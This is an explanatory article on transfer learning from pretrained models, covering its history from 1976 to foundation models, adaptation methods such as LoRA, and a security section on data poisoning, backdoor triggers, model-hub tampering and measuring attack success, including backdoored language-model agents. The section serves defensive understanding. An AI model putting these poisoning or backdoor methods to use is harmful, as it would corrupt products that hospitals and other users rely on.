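# Transfer learning from pretrained models: history, commercial use and security risks

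## Transfer learning and the points where a reused model can be attacked

Transfer learning is a machine learning technique in which a model trained on one task is the starting point for a model that does another. The first training usually takes far more data and computing than the second, so reusing a model can save a lot of both, and most commercial machine learning now starts from a model that someone else trained. Reuse also carries a risk, because anything an outsider put into the first model may still be there in the second.

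For example, a hospital may want software to find tumours in tissue slides, the thin stained slices that a scanner turns into very large images. If it has only a few thousand slides labelled by its own pathologists, too few to train a large image model from scratch, it can download a model that another organisation trained on millions of everyday photographs and adapt it. The initial general training is *pretraining*, and the job the model learned there is the *source task*. The downloaded model is the *base model*. The hospital mostly wants its *encoder*, the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers (*features*) for later layers to use. Finding tumours is the *downstream task*, and it is also a *safety-critical use*, meaning that a wrong output can injure or kill people.

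Roth, Koch and colleagues (2024) followed this approach in *Low-resource finetuning of foundation models beats state-of-the-art in histopathology*. They started from DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on 142 million natural images, and trained it further on colorectal cancer tissue with a single graphics processor (GPU). This took two hours on one dataset and three days on the other, whereas training CTransPath, an encoder built for tissue, had taken 12,000 GPU-hours. They then tested how well both models recognised a genetic trait of the tumours in an outside collection of slides, using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The extra training raised the small version of DINOv2 from 0.72 to 0.85. CTransPath scored 0.82, close enough that the two may be equally good.

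A hospital today might well pick an encoder pretrained on tissue images instead. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Histopathology Foundation Models for Ovarian Cancer Subtype Classification*, Breen, Allen and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 1,864 slides from Leeds hospitals and got their best result with one such encoder, H-optimus-0. Using a tissue encoder changes the accuracy, but the hospital still depends on a model trained by people it doesn't know.

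A *domain shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. The hospital faces one when it uses a model trained on photographs of dogs and cars to analyze slides of stained cells, which look very different. Another occurs if a second hospital uses the finished product with a different scanner or staining routine.

### Three ways to adapt a base model

The method that needs the least computation keeps the encoder's weights fixed. The hospital runs each image through the encoder, saves the features and trains only a new final layer on them. Researchers call the fixed layers *frozen layers* and the procedure linear probing. The encoder *g* turns an image *x* into features *z* = *g*(*x*), and the final layer multiplies them by a matrix *W* to give one score per class. The small DINOv2 has 21 million weights and produces 384 features, so a final layer that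 separates "tumour" from "no tumour" has 2 × 384 = 768 weights. Once the features have been computed, an ordinary computer can fit these 768 weights from a modest number of labelled examples. However, the final layer can use only the information that the encoder already extracts.

*Fine-tuning* continues training the base model itself on the new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. A model with millions of adjustable weights and few slides to learn from can memorise its training examples, so full fine-tuning generally needs more labelled data. It also needs more memory, because a common training method stores three additional numbers for every weight it adjusts.

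*LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the base weights fixed and trains a small matrix product that is added to them. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) used it to train 2 million weights out of 633 million. LoRA saves memory and storage but not necessarily time, because the computation still passes through the whole encoder. *AdaptAD* (2026) adapts an 88-million-weight model to judge the stage of Alzheimer's disease. Five training runs on one 11-gigabyte consumer GPU took a total of about 2.9 hours with a frozen encoder, 4.4 hours with full fine-tuning and 4.9 hours with LoRA.

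How much adaptation a model needs depends a good deal on the domain shift. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell dividing cells from lookalikes. Pathologists count dividing cells to help judge how aggressive a tumour is. All the study's experiments ran on one consumer GPU.

| Encoder, on tumour slides from dogs | Frozen, new final layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
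|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, pretrained on photographs | 0.69 | – | 0.87 |
| DINOv3 (small), pretrained on web images | 0.68 | 0.78 | – |
| Six encoders pretrained on tissue | 0.81–0.85 | 0.84–0.88 | – |

*Scores are AUROC with all the training data.*

For a hospital using an encoder pretrained on photographs, a new final layer alone would probably not be enough. It is less clear whether LoRA would be. The DINOv3 score of 0.78 is a rough figure because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With the tissue encoders, LoRA performed almost as well with a tenth of the training data as with all of it. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), where the models outlined polyps in the bowel, LoRA equalled or slightly beat full fine-tuning on overlap with the correct outline across five test sets, although full fine-tuning adjusted 37 times as many weights. However,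 LoRA marked more healthy tissue as polyp than full fine-tuning did on the three sets least like the training data.

A model that looked adequate can fail after the second domain shift, from one clinical setting to another. When Ammeling and colleagues trained on one tumour type and tested on four others, the frozen ResNet50 fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, while H-optimus-0 with LoRA still scored 0.88.

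### From collected data to a working product

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. For example, a small coloured square in the corner of a slide image could make a classifier answer "no tumour". An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with access to the weights, by training the behaviour in directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls the second method model poisoning.

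The hospital's base model is an *open-weight model*, which means people can download its trained weights. It comes from a *model hub*, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models. Hugging Face hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to the British defence institute RUSI. There are six steps between the first photograph and the hospital's screen, and different people can have access to each one.

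| Link | Who could tamper | What they would need to control | What the hospital can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Owners of websites that the collector copies; a dishonest data supplier | Some training images, perhaps their labels | Often just a description of the dataset |
| Pretraining | The developer, an employee, a supplier of training software | The weights or the training code | A description of the method; test scores |
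| Publication | Someone who uploads an altered copy; an intruder at the hub | The file that users download | The publisher's name, the file, perhaps a signature |
| Download | Someone on the network or inside the hospital's storage | The file in transit or at rest | Whether the file matches the published one |
| Adaptation | A supplier of slides or labels; staff with access to the weights | Some of the slides, or the weights | Every slide and label; the training run |
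| Deployment | Anyone who can place the trigger in an image | The input | Each image and each output |

The hospital can see least at the start of the chain, where one act of tampering can affect every product built on the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, without breaking into anything. Later downloads then include the new content. The attacker still does not control how the developer trains the model.

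Access to the weights gives an attacker more control. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes backdoors that an attacker can add to a finished, harmless model with write access and a very small dataset. The attacker therefore need not have pretrained the model, and could be an employee or a third party. In a scenario from *Secure Transfer Learning*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a third party takes a clean encoder, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result to a hub. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that the attack surface is much wider than the training data on which researchers have concentrated, and includes software dependencies and the hub itself. Some attackers hide code in the model file to take over the computer that loads it, rather than change the model's behaviour. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*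 (2026) treats this as a separate threat that uses the same channels.

Hashes and digital signatures give the hospital a good check against a swapped file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a digital signature ties the file to the publisher's key. *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning of neural networks, already recommended signatures. It also reported a published model whose file matched neither of the hashes its page had ever listed, probably because the publisher forgot to update them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA now signs all the models it publishes on its own hub. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes limited adoption of signing elsewhere and no standard integrity check across platforms.

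A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model was free of tampering before it was published. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2025), guidance that the Australian government released with security agencies from seven other countries, warns that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and miss any earlier change. If someone poisoned the publisher's training data, the resulting model would still carry a genuine signature. Addressing this would require a reliable link between a model and its training data, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the lack of an efficient way to create one as an open problem.

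The hospital can inspect everything during adaptation, but inspection may not be enough if it buys slides from outside. Zhang and colleagues consider a dishonest supplier that provides both the encoder and the training data, with the same trigger in each. Cleaning only one of them could then leave the backdoor working. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests similar attacks on language-model agents, through poisoned training data and through a backdoored base model, so the problem extends beyond images.

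Deployment is an obstacle for the attacker because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and test data. In the hospital, someone would have to gain access to the scanner, the image archive or the glass slide. Triggers are easier to deliver where the public supplies the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An attacker could also, in principle, choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the colour cast of one make of scanner.

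### Counting attack success

Researchers describe a backdoored model by its *clean accuracy* and its *attack success rate*. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which for an image classifier usually means assigning them to one target class.

Test images that already belong to the target class inflate the attack success rate. Suppose a researcher adds the trigger to 1,000 test images, 100 of which already belong to the target class. A model with no backdoor that classifies every image correctly despite the trigger will still put those 100 in the target class and score 10%. The problem is worse with only two classes. If half of the hospital's 1,000 test slides are free of tumours and the attacker's target is "no tumour", such a model scores 50%.

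Zhang and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, which brings the perfect model down to 0 out of 900. Real models make mistakes, though. One that mistakes 45 of those 900 images for the target class, trigger or no trigger, still scores 5%. Stricter studies therefore count only predictions that flip:

flip rate = (images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class with the trigger but not without it) ÷ (all images from other classes)

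The error-prone but harmless model now scores 0 out of 900. Whether an attack seems to work can depend on which count is used. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports both, and on tumour slides one older attack scores 57% by the ordinary count and 1.9% by flips. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, since almost any pattern pasted onto an image will change a few predictions. It can be compared with the flip rate that the same trigger produces on a clean model.

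High clean accuracy does not show that a model is free of backdoors, because the attacker wants high clean accuracy too. Zhang and colleagues include it in their definition of a successful attack. In one of their experiments, on small photographs and with no defence in place, a classifier trained on partly poisoned data classified 85% of ordinary images correctly and 92% of triggered images from other classes as the attacker's target class.

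The hospital's own test would miss this because its slides don't contain the trigger. Using ten times as many slides would measure clean accuracy more precisely, but they still wouldn't contain the trigger. Testing every possible trigger is impractical because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values, and a trigger may involve any of them. The Australian guidance recommends regular performance testing, which can catch poisoning that makes a model worse overall, but it also describes a backdoored model as "performing normally otherwise".

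Examining the model or its training data directly has a more fundamental problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a tumour classifier could learn to treat a pathologist's ink mark as a sign of cancer, which is the same sort of association as a backdoor even though nobody planted it.

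## How transfer learning developed, from 1976 to foundation models

Research on transfer learning in neural networks began in the 1970s, using networks with one layer of trainable weights and 35-pixel images. In 1976 Stevo Bozinovski, an engineer, and Ante Fulgosi, a psychologist at the University of Zagreb, published a paper in Croatian on how earlier learning affects the training of a *perceptron*, an early kind of neural network. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) describes the work in English.

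Bozinovski and Fulgosi used a perceptron that kept a separate list of weights for each class. To classify an image, it added up each class's weights at the dark pixels and picked the class with the highest total. If it picked the wrong class, it received a lesson, which added the image to the correct class's weights. The researchers wanted to know how many lessons a new task would take if the perceptron started with the weights from an earlier task.

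Take the letters E and F. Suppose E has 18 dark pixels and F has 14, all of which are also dark in E. Every lesson on E then raises class E's score by 18 on the image of E, but also by 14 on the image of F. Every lesson on F raises class F's score by 14 on both images. After *n*<sub>E</sub> lessons on E and *n*<sub>F</sub> on F, the perceptron gets both letters right if

18*n*<sub>E</sub> − 14*n*<sub>F</sub> > *d*<sub>E</sub>  and  14*n*<sub>F</sub> − 14*n*<sub>E</sub> > *d*<sub>F</sub>

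Here *d*<sub>E</sub> and *d*<sub>F</sub> are how far the wrong class leads on images E and F before the lessons start. Earlier learning enters the calculation only through these two values. Without earlier learning, both are zero, and the smallest solution is four lessons on E and five on F, exactly the number Bozinovski's network needed.

If an earlier task left class E ahead by 20 on the image of E, so that *d*<sub>E</sub> = −20, a single lesson on F is enough. If the earlier task instead left class E ahead by 20 on the image of F, the perceptron needs at least 18 lessons, twice as many as from scratch. Researchers call the first case *positive transfer* and the second *negative transfer*.

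On a graph with *n*<sub>E</sub> on one axis and *n*<sub>F</sub> on the other, the solutions fill a wedge. The more the two patterns overlap, the narrower the wedge and the harder it is to find whole numbers of lessons that fall inside it. Earlier learning changes where training starts relative to the wedge, but not the wedge's width. A badly chosen sequence of lessons may never reach the wedge, but Bozinovski also proves that if the two patterns differ, some sequence will, whatever the network learned before.

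Experiments between 1976 and 1978 showed both kinds of transfer.

| Letters learned before | New letters | Lessons needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 2 |
| E, F | A, B | 8 |
| None | E, F, T | 12 |
| A, B, T | E, F, T | 3 |

These experiments are very small, and the drop from 12 lessons to 3 is probably partly due to luck. The wedge for E and F is so narrow that a small shift in the starting point can greatly change the number of lessons needed.

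In 1980 and 1981 Bozinovski ran a larger test at the University of Massachusetts, using the alphabets of three computer terminals. Learning one terminal's 26 letters from scratch took the network 395 trials, counting both lessons and checks, but only 178 after it had learned another terminal's alphabet. With a second pair of alphabets, the number of trials fell from 545 to 199. Both results showed positive transfer, which is unsurprising because 16 of the 26 letters looked the same on all three terminals. The experiments measured how quickly the network learned its training images and did not test it on new ones.

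### Pratt's method for choosing what to keep

By the early 1990s researchers were training networks with *hidden units*, which sit between the input and the output. They used backpropagation, which adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. Pratt, Mostow and Kamm (1991), in *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, took weights from small networks trained on parts of a speech recognition task and used them as starting weights for a larger network. On two such tasks this made training up to ten times faster than starting with random weights.

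The simplest method, *literal transfer*, copies all the final weights of the old network into the new one. It often gave worse results than starting from random weights. A year later, Pratt explained why and offered a remedy in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*.

Each hidden unit divides the data with a boundary and responds differently on each side. With two input features the boundary is a line, and with more it is a *hyperplane*. Some inherited hyperplanes separate the classes of the new task well, while others are in the wrong place and need to move. Hyperplanes with large weights hardly move, because backpropagation multiplies each adjustment by *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the unit's output between 0 and 1. At an output of 0.5 this factor is 0.25. Large weights push outputs towards 0 or 1, and at 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, so learning is 25 times slower. Shrinking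 all the weights would let the badly placed hyperplanes move, but the well-placed ones would also move out of position.

Discriminability-based transfer (DBT) treats each hyperplane according to its usefulness for the new task:

1. Score every inherited hyperplane on the new training data, by how much knowing an example's side of the boundary reveals about its class.
2. Rescale the scores so that the best one equals a chosen number *S*, and multiply each hyperplane's weights by its score. This leaves the hyperplane where it is but makes a useful one hard to move and a less useful one easy to move.
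3. If a hyperplane scores below a chosen cutoff *C*, shrink its weights to 0.5 or less. If its weights are extremely unequal, replace them with random ones.
4. Give the connections from the hidden units to the output small random weights.
5. Train the whole network on the new task in the ordinary way.

The score comes from research on decision trees. For *N* examples, of which *x<sub>ij</sub>* belong to class *j* and lie on side *i*, it is

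(1/*N*) × (Σ *x<sub>ij</sub>* log *x<sub>ij</sub>* − Σ *x<sub>i·</sub>* log *x<sub>i·</sub>* − Σ *x<sub>·j</sub>* log *x<sub>·j</sub>* + *N* log *N*)

where *x<sub>i·</sub>* counts all examples on side *i* and *x<sub>·j</sub>* all examples of class *j*. Suppose there are ten slides with tumours and ten without. With logarithms to base 2, a hyperplane that puts all the tumours on one side and all the healthy slides on the other scores 1. If eight of each ten fall on their own side, it scores 0.28, and if each side holds an equal mix, it scores 0.

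In a small demonstration, a network took about 3,100 passes through the data after literal transfer, 600 from a random start and 390 with DBT. Pratt then compared DBT with random starts on seven tasks, including recognising men's vowels after training on women's, and diagnosing heart disease in Swiss patients after training on Hungarian ones. DBT was faster on six tasks and equally fast on the seventh, and final accuracy was the same on all seven. On one vowel task, DBT saved over 30 million weight updates. Literal transfer ended with significantly lower accuracy than random starts. However, to use DBT, Pratt had to find good values of *S* and *C* for each pair of tasks through short trial runs.

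Today's full fine-tuning is much closer to literal transfer than to DBT, because it starts from an exact copy of the encoder's weights. The scale of pretraining is probably a major reason it now works so well. An encoder trained on millions of varied images has many more features that suit a new task than a network trained on one group of speakers.

### Who was first

For a long time people credited Pratt with the earliest work on transfer in machine learning. Bozinovski notes that Wikipedia still did so in October 2020 and argues that the credit belongs to the 1976 paper. He says that paper remained obscure mainly because it appeared in Croatian. He knows of no other work on transfer in neural networks between 1972 and 1985.

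Bozinovski has the better claim to being first. The 1976 paper named transfer of learning in its title, gave a mathematical model of it and proposed an index to measure it. Pratt wrote in 1992 that the 1991 paper with Mostow and Kamm had introduced the idea of transfer between neural networks, but also cited a 1988 report by Gale Martin as an example of work on literal transfer. Pratt added a way to decide which parts of an old network with hidden units to keep, and a comparison on data not used to train the networks. The 1976 model covers neither, though it described negative transfer about 15 years before Pratt tried to prevent it.

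The evidence that the 1976 paper influenced later work is much weaker than the evidence that it came first. Pratt's 1992 paper does not cite Bozinovski, and the research that followed grew out of the work of the 1990s. The argument that the 1976 paper came first also comes mostly from one of its authors, although two of the follow-up papers, from 1977 and 1978, are available online.

### Learning several tasks together

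In 1995, research on transfer was scattered under names such as "lifelong learning" and "sequential learning". Six researchers, including Pratt, organised a workshop on the subject after that year's NIPS conference, a leading meeting on neural networks. Caruana (1995), in *NIPS 95 Workshop on Transfer*, announced it as "Learning to Learn", planned for 1 and 2 December in Vail, Colorado. The organisers wanted to discuss how to recognise related tasks and how to predict whether transfer would help or hurt. A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed, and Pratt and Thrun (1997), in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, said it would not have been possible without the workshop.

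One article in that issue, Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997), trained a network on several tasks at once. The tasks had separate outputs but shared a layer of hidden units, so features learned for one task were available to the others. In one experiment, a network steered a simulated car using a strip of road image. Training it to output eight other things as well, such as the position of the road's edges, reduced its steering error by 15 to 30% without additional images.

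Caruana also tried the method on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals, to find patients at low risk of dying who might be treated at home. Laboratory results would have helped, but doctors usually get them only after admitting a patient, so Caruana used 35 laboratory results as extra outputs during training and ignored those outputs afterwards. Among the 30% of patients the model rated safest, 1.97% died, compared with 2.10% when the model was trained without the extra outputs. Across five such cut-offs, the model trained with them made roughly 5 to 10% fewer errors, although the difference was statistically significant at only three.

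Caruana tested whether the extra outputs helped only by adding noise or changing the speed of learning. He shuffled the extra answers among the training examples so that they no longer matched the inputs, and the benefit disappeared. The improvement must have come from information in the related tasks, which the network could use because the tasks shared its hidden layer. An encoder that serves many products relies on the same kind of sharing, but its developer finishes training it before the later tasks arrive.

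By 2010 the literature was large enough that researchers needed a common vocabulary, and Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* supplied the one that many later papers use. It defines a *domain* as a set of possible inputs and the probability of each input, and a *task* as a set of possible labels and a function that predicts the label from the input. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and task to improve the prediction function for a target domain and task, when the domains, the tasks, or both differ. It differs from multitask learning in that the goal is mainly to improve performance on the target task, rather than on all tasks equally.

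Pan and Yang distinguish three settings, which the hospital from the previous section could meet in the following forms:

| Setting | Tasks | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Different | Some for the target | Adapt a photograph model to find tumours, using labelled slides |
| Transductive | The same | Source only | Adjust a finished tumour classifier to another hospital's scanner, using unlabelled slides |
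| Unsupervised | Different | None | Use features from unlabelled photographs to group unlabelled slides |

Pan and Yang also sort methods by what they reuse. Some reuse source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target data. Others reuse features, as a hospital does with a frozen encoder, or parameters, which is the closest match to fine-tuning. The rest reuse relationships among data points. Pan and Yang observed that most research simply assumed that source and target were related, and they called avoiding negative transfer an important open issue.

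### One network for many vision tasks

Researchers had usually chosen a source task because it resembled the target. That changed after a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won a 2012 contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The photographs came from ImageNet, a database of more than a million labelled images. In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained a copy of the network, froze its weights and used its features for tasks outside the contest.

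Donahue and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features using Caltech-101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, with 30 pictures per category. It reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the previous best method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features. On photographs of bird species, an existing method that first locates the parts of the bird improved from 51.0% to 65.0% when they replaced its features with theirs. The older methods had not used ImageNet, so the gains reflect the additional data as well as the network. But the network's design alone could not explain the gains, because with random weights the network did about as well as hand-designed features.

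The features also worked better under a domain shift. Donahue and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon product photos and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object in an office. Its accuracy was 11% with an older type of feature and 52% with theirs.

For practitioners, the release of the weights mattered as much as the results. Anyone could download the network and extract features from about 40 images per second on an ordinary eight-core computer, without a GPU. Users no longer had to collect ImageNet or train on it themselves, and few would have had a reason to examine how others had collected the data or trained the network.

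In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used OverFeat, a network that another group had trained and published. They turned each image into 4,096 features and trained a linear classifier for each task, choosing tasks that were progressively less like the network's original one. On 67 types of indoor scene, such as bakeries and operating rooms, they reached 69.0% accuracy. The best earlier method without a neural network, which took weeks to select and train its detectors, had reached 64.0%.

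Without cropped and rotated copies of the training images and a small mathematical adjustment to the features, the score fell to 58.4%, below two of the older methods. The approach also did worse than older methods at finding other pictures of the same sculpture. Still, Razavian and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare any new recognition method with pretrained features and a simple classifier, which would help show whether a specialised system was worth the effort of building.

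Fine-tuning could improve on frozen features. Razavian and colleagues cite work by Ross Girshick and colleagues on finding objects in photographs, in which fine-tuning raised the score on a standard measure of precision from 46.2 with frozen features to 53.1. Jason Yosinski and colleagues soon measured which layers transfer best. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng forecast that transfer learning would drive the next wave of commercial machine learning.

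### Language models, CLIP and the term "foundation model"

ImageNet depended on people to label its pictures. A *language model* needs no such labels, because it learns to predict missing or upcoming words, which the text itself supplies. Developers already used pretrained word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. In 2018 four projects showed that developers could reuse much more of a network.

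ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, took a language model trained on Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and then fine-tuned it as a classifier. It reduced errors by 18 to 24% on most of the six text classification datasets tested. The same method worked on film reviews, questions and news articles, so developers no longer had to design a network for each new classification task.

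ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used a frozen language model to extract features for each word that depended on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" had different features near "river" than near "loan". Developers could improve existing systems by adding these features, without rebuilding the systems. When Matthew Peters and colleagues added them to a question-answering system, its score on the SQuAD test rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

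OpenAI's first GPT model learned to predict the next word in several thousand unpublished books. After fine-tuning, it set records on 9 of 12 language tasks, which included answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The network needed only minor changes from task to task, whereas most earlier systems had used a separate design for each kind of task.

Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, 7.7 points above the previous best. Google published the weights, and fine-tuning took about an hour on one of Google's cloud processors or a few hours on a GPU. A small team could therefore build a strong text classifier from a model it could not have afforded to train.

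In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It uses one encoder for images and another for text. Training pushed the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To build a classifier, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose features are closest to the image's. On ImageNet it matched the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet50 without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet50 had used.

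With CLIP, a user could make a new classifier just by naming its classes, without adapting the model. This would have served the hospital poorly, because OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP used in this way was weak on several specialised tasks, including detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. The dataset was also too large for anyone to check every image and caption by hand.

In August 2021 Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term *foundation model* for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples were BERT, CLIP and GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT. They chose the word "foundation" to suggest something unfinished that supports many other things. They also warned of what they called homogenization. Almost all the best language systems of the time came from a handful of base models,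 so an improvement to one could benefit every product built on it, and a defect could spread just as widely.

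## What an adapted model keeps from its pretrained base

Adaptation leaves much of the base model in place, which is why a hospital can build a good tumour classifier from a few thousand slides. For the same reason, faults in the base model can carry over into the finished product. How much of the base model remains depends on the layer, the method of adaptation and the new data.

### General and specific layers

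In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer one layer at a time. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. A network trained normally on one half classified 62.5% of test images correctly.

They then copied the first *n* layers of network A into a new network, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those layers on B. If the new network also reached 62.5%, the copied layers were *general*, meaning as useful for B as for A. If it fell short, they were at least partly *specific* to A. Yosinski and colleagues did this for every *n* from 1 to 7. As a control, they also copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B.

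The first two layers, which respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. The control network also lost accuracy when the copied layers ended in the middle of the network, even though its frozen layers had come from the same task. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the first training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that adjustment on their own. This explains most of the loss at layers 3 to 5. At layers 6 and 7 the control did nearly as well as the original network, so the loss there came mainly from features too specific to task A.

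Accuracy also fell further when the tasks were less alike. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, freezing seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Features from the distant task still worked better than random weights, and the network was close to guessing once three layers had random weights.

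Fine-tuning the copied layers removed these losses. The fine-tuned networks beat those trained only on B by an average of 1.6%, or 2.1% with at least five copied layers. Longer training does not explain the gain, because the control networks trained for as long without improving. The fine-tuned networks had kept something learned from A through 450,000 training steps on B. The hospital has far fewer images than B had, so its fine-tuning would probably erase less.

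### How far the weights move

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared networks trained from ImageNet weights with networks trained from random weights. It measured the distance between two networks as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

| Target data | Base model to fine-tuned model | Between two fine-tuned models | Between two models trained from scratch |
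|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 195 | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 |

On the first three datasets, the fine-tuned models stayed much closer to their starting point than two models trained from scratch were to each other. On X-rays the difference was small. Fine-tuning on X-rays also changed the features a lot. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the base and fine-tuned models scored 0.62 at the first layer and 0.05 at the last group of layers. A hospital therefore can't assume that the later layers of a fine-tuned encoder still work as they did in the base model.

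Neyshabur and colleagues also mixed the weights of two fine-tuned models in varying proportions. The mixtures performed about as well as the originals, whereas mixtures of two models trained from scratch did much worse. The fine-tuned models tended to misclassify the same images. Two companies that separately adapt the same base model may therefore have products that make some of the same mistakes.

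Some of the benefit of pretraining does not come from reusing features. Neyshabur and colleagues shuffled blocks of the target images, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. Pretrained networks still learned faster than networks trained from scratch, even when each block was a single pixel. Pretraining on artificial data can similarly speed up learning. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a model pretrained on the output of random computations reached about the same final performance on real data as one trained from scratch, but roughly a million examples sooner.

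More pretraining can reduce how far the weights need to move during fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network design on between 600 and 30,000 hours of brain-wave recordings and then fine-tuned every weight. With more pretraining, the weights moved less relative to their original size, yet average performance rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The middle and late layers adapted most, while the features of the early layers stayed fairly stable.

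LoRA restricts the change by design. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and computes

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 16 is the *rank* of the update. Together *B* and *A* have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the number in *W*.

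The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so LoRA can change every entry of the combined matrix. But *BA* first reduces each input to 16 numbers, so an input can vary in at least 4,096 − 16 = 4,080 independent directions without changing *BA*'s output. The layer treats variation in those directions exactly as the base model did. Removing *BA* restores the original model, including any backdoor it had.

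### How much task data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of task data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. With little fine-tuning data, the answer followed a simple formula:

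*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* × *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> × *N*<sup>β</sup>

Here *D*<sub>T</sub> is the extra data that pretraining replaces and *D*<sub>F</sub> is the fine-tuning data, both measured in characters. *N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode words and their positions. For transfer from English to Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a *D*<sub>T</sub> of about 142 million characters, 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of roughly 1,000 times off their measured curves for this case, so the formula is only approximate. With ten times as much Python, *D*<sub>T</sub> grows by only half and the ratio falls to about 72, so pretraining helps most, in relative terms, when fine-tuning data is scarce.

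The content of the pretraining data matters too. When half of the data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, this pretraining would replace about 545 million characters, nearly four times as many as pretraining on English alone.

The formula fails when fine-tuning data is plentiful. In that case, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, and training on far more Python did not close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*. It is a modern case of negative transfer, although they did little tuning of their training settings and think better ones might have prevented it. They also tested transfer only to Python, and *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that they did not examine how the amount of pretraining data affects transfer.

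Three years earlier, He, Girshick and Dollár had found in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) that pretraining could be unnecessary for finding objects in photographs. They trained the same detector on different amounts of data from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes, with and without ImageNet pretraining.

| Training images | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
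|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
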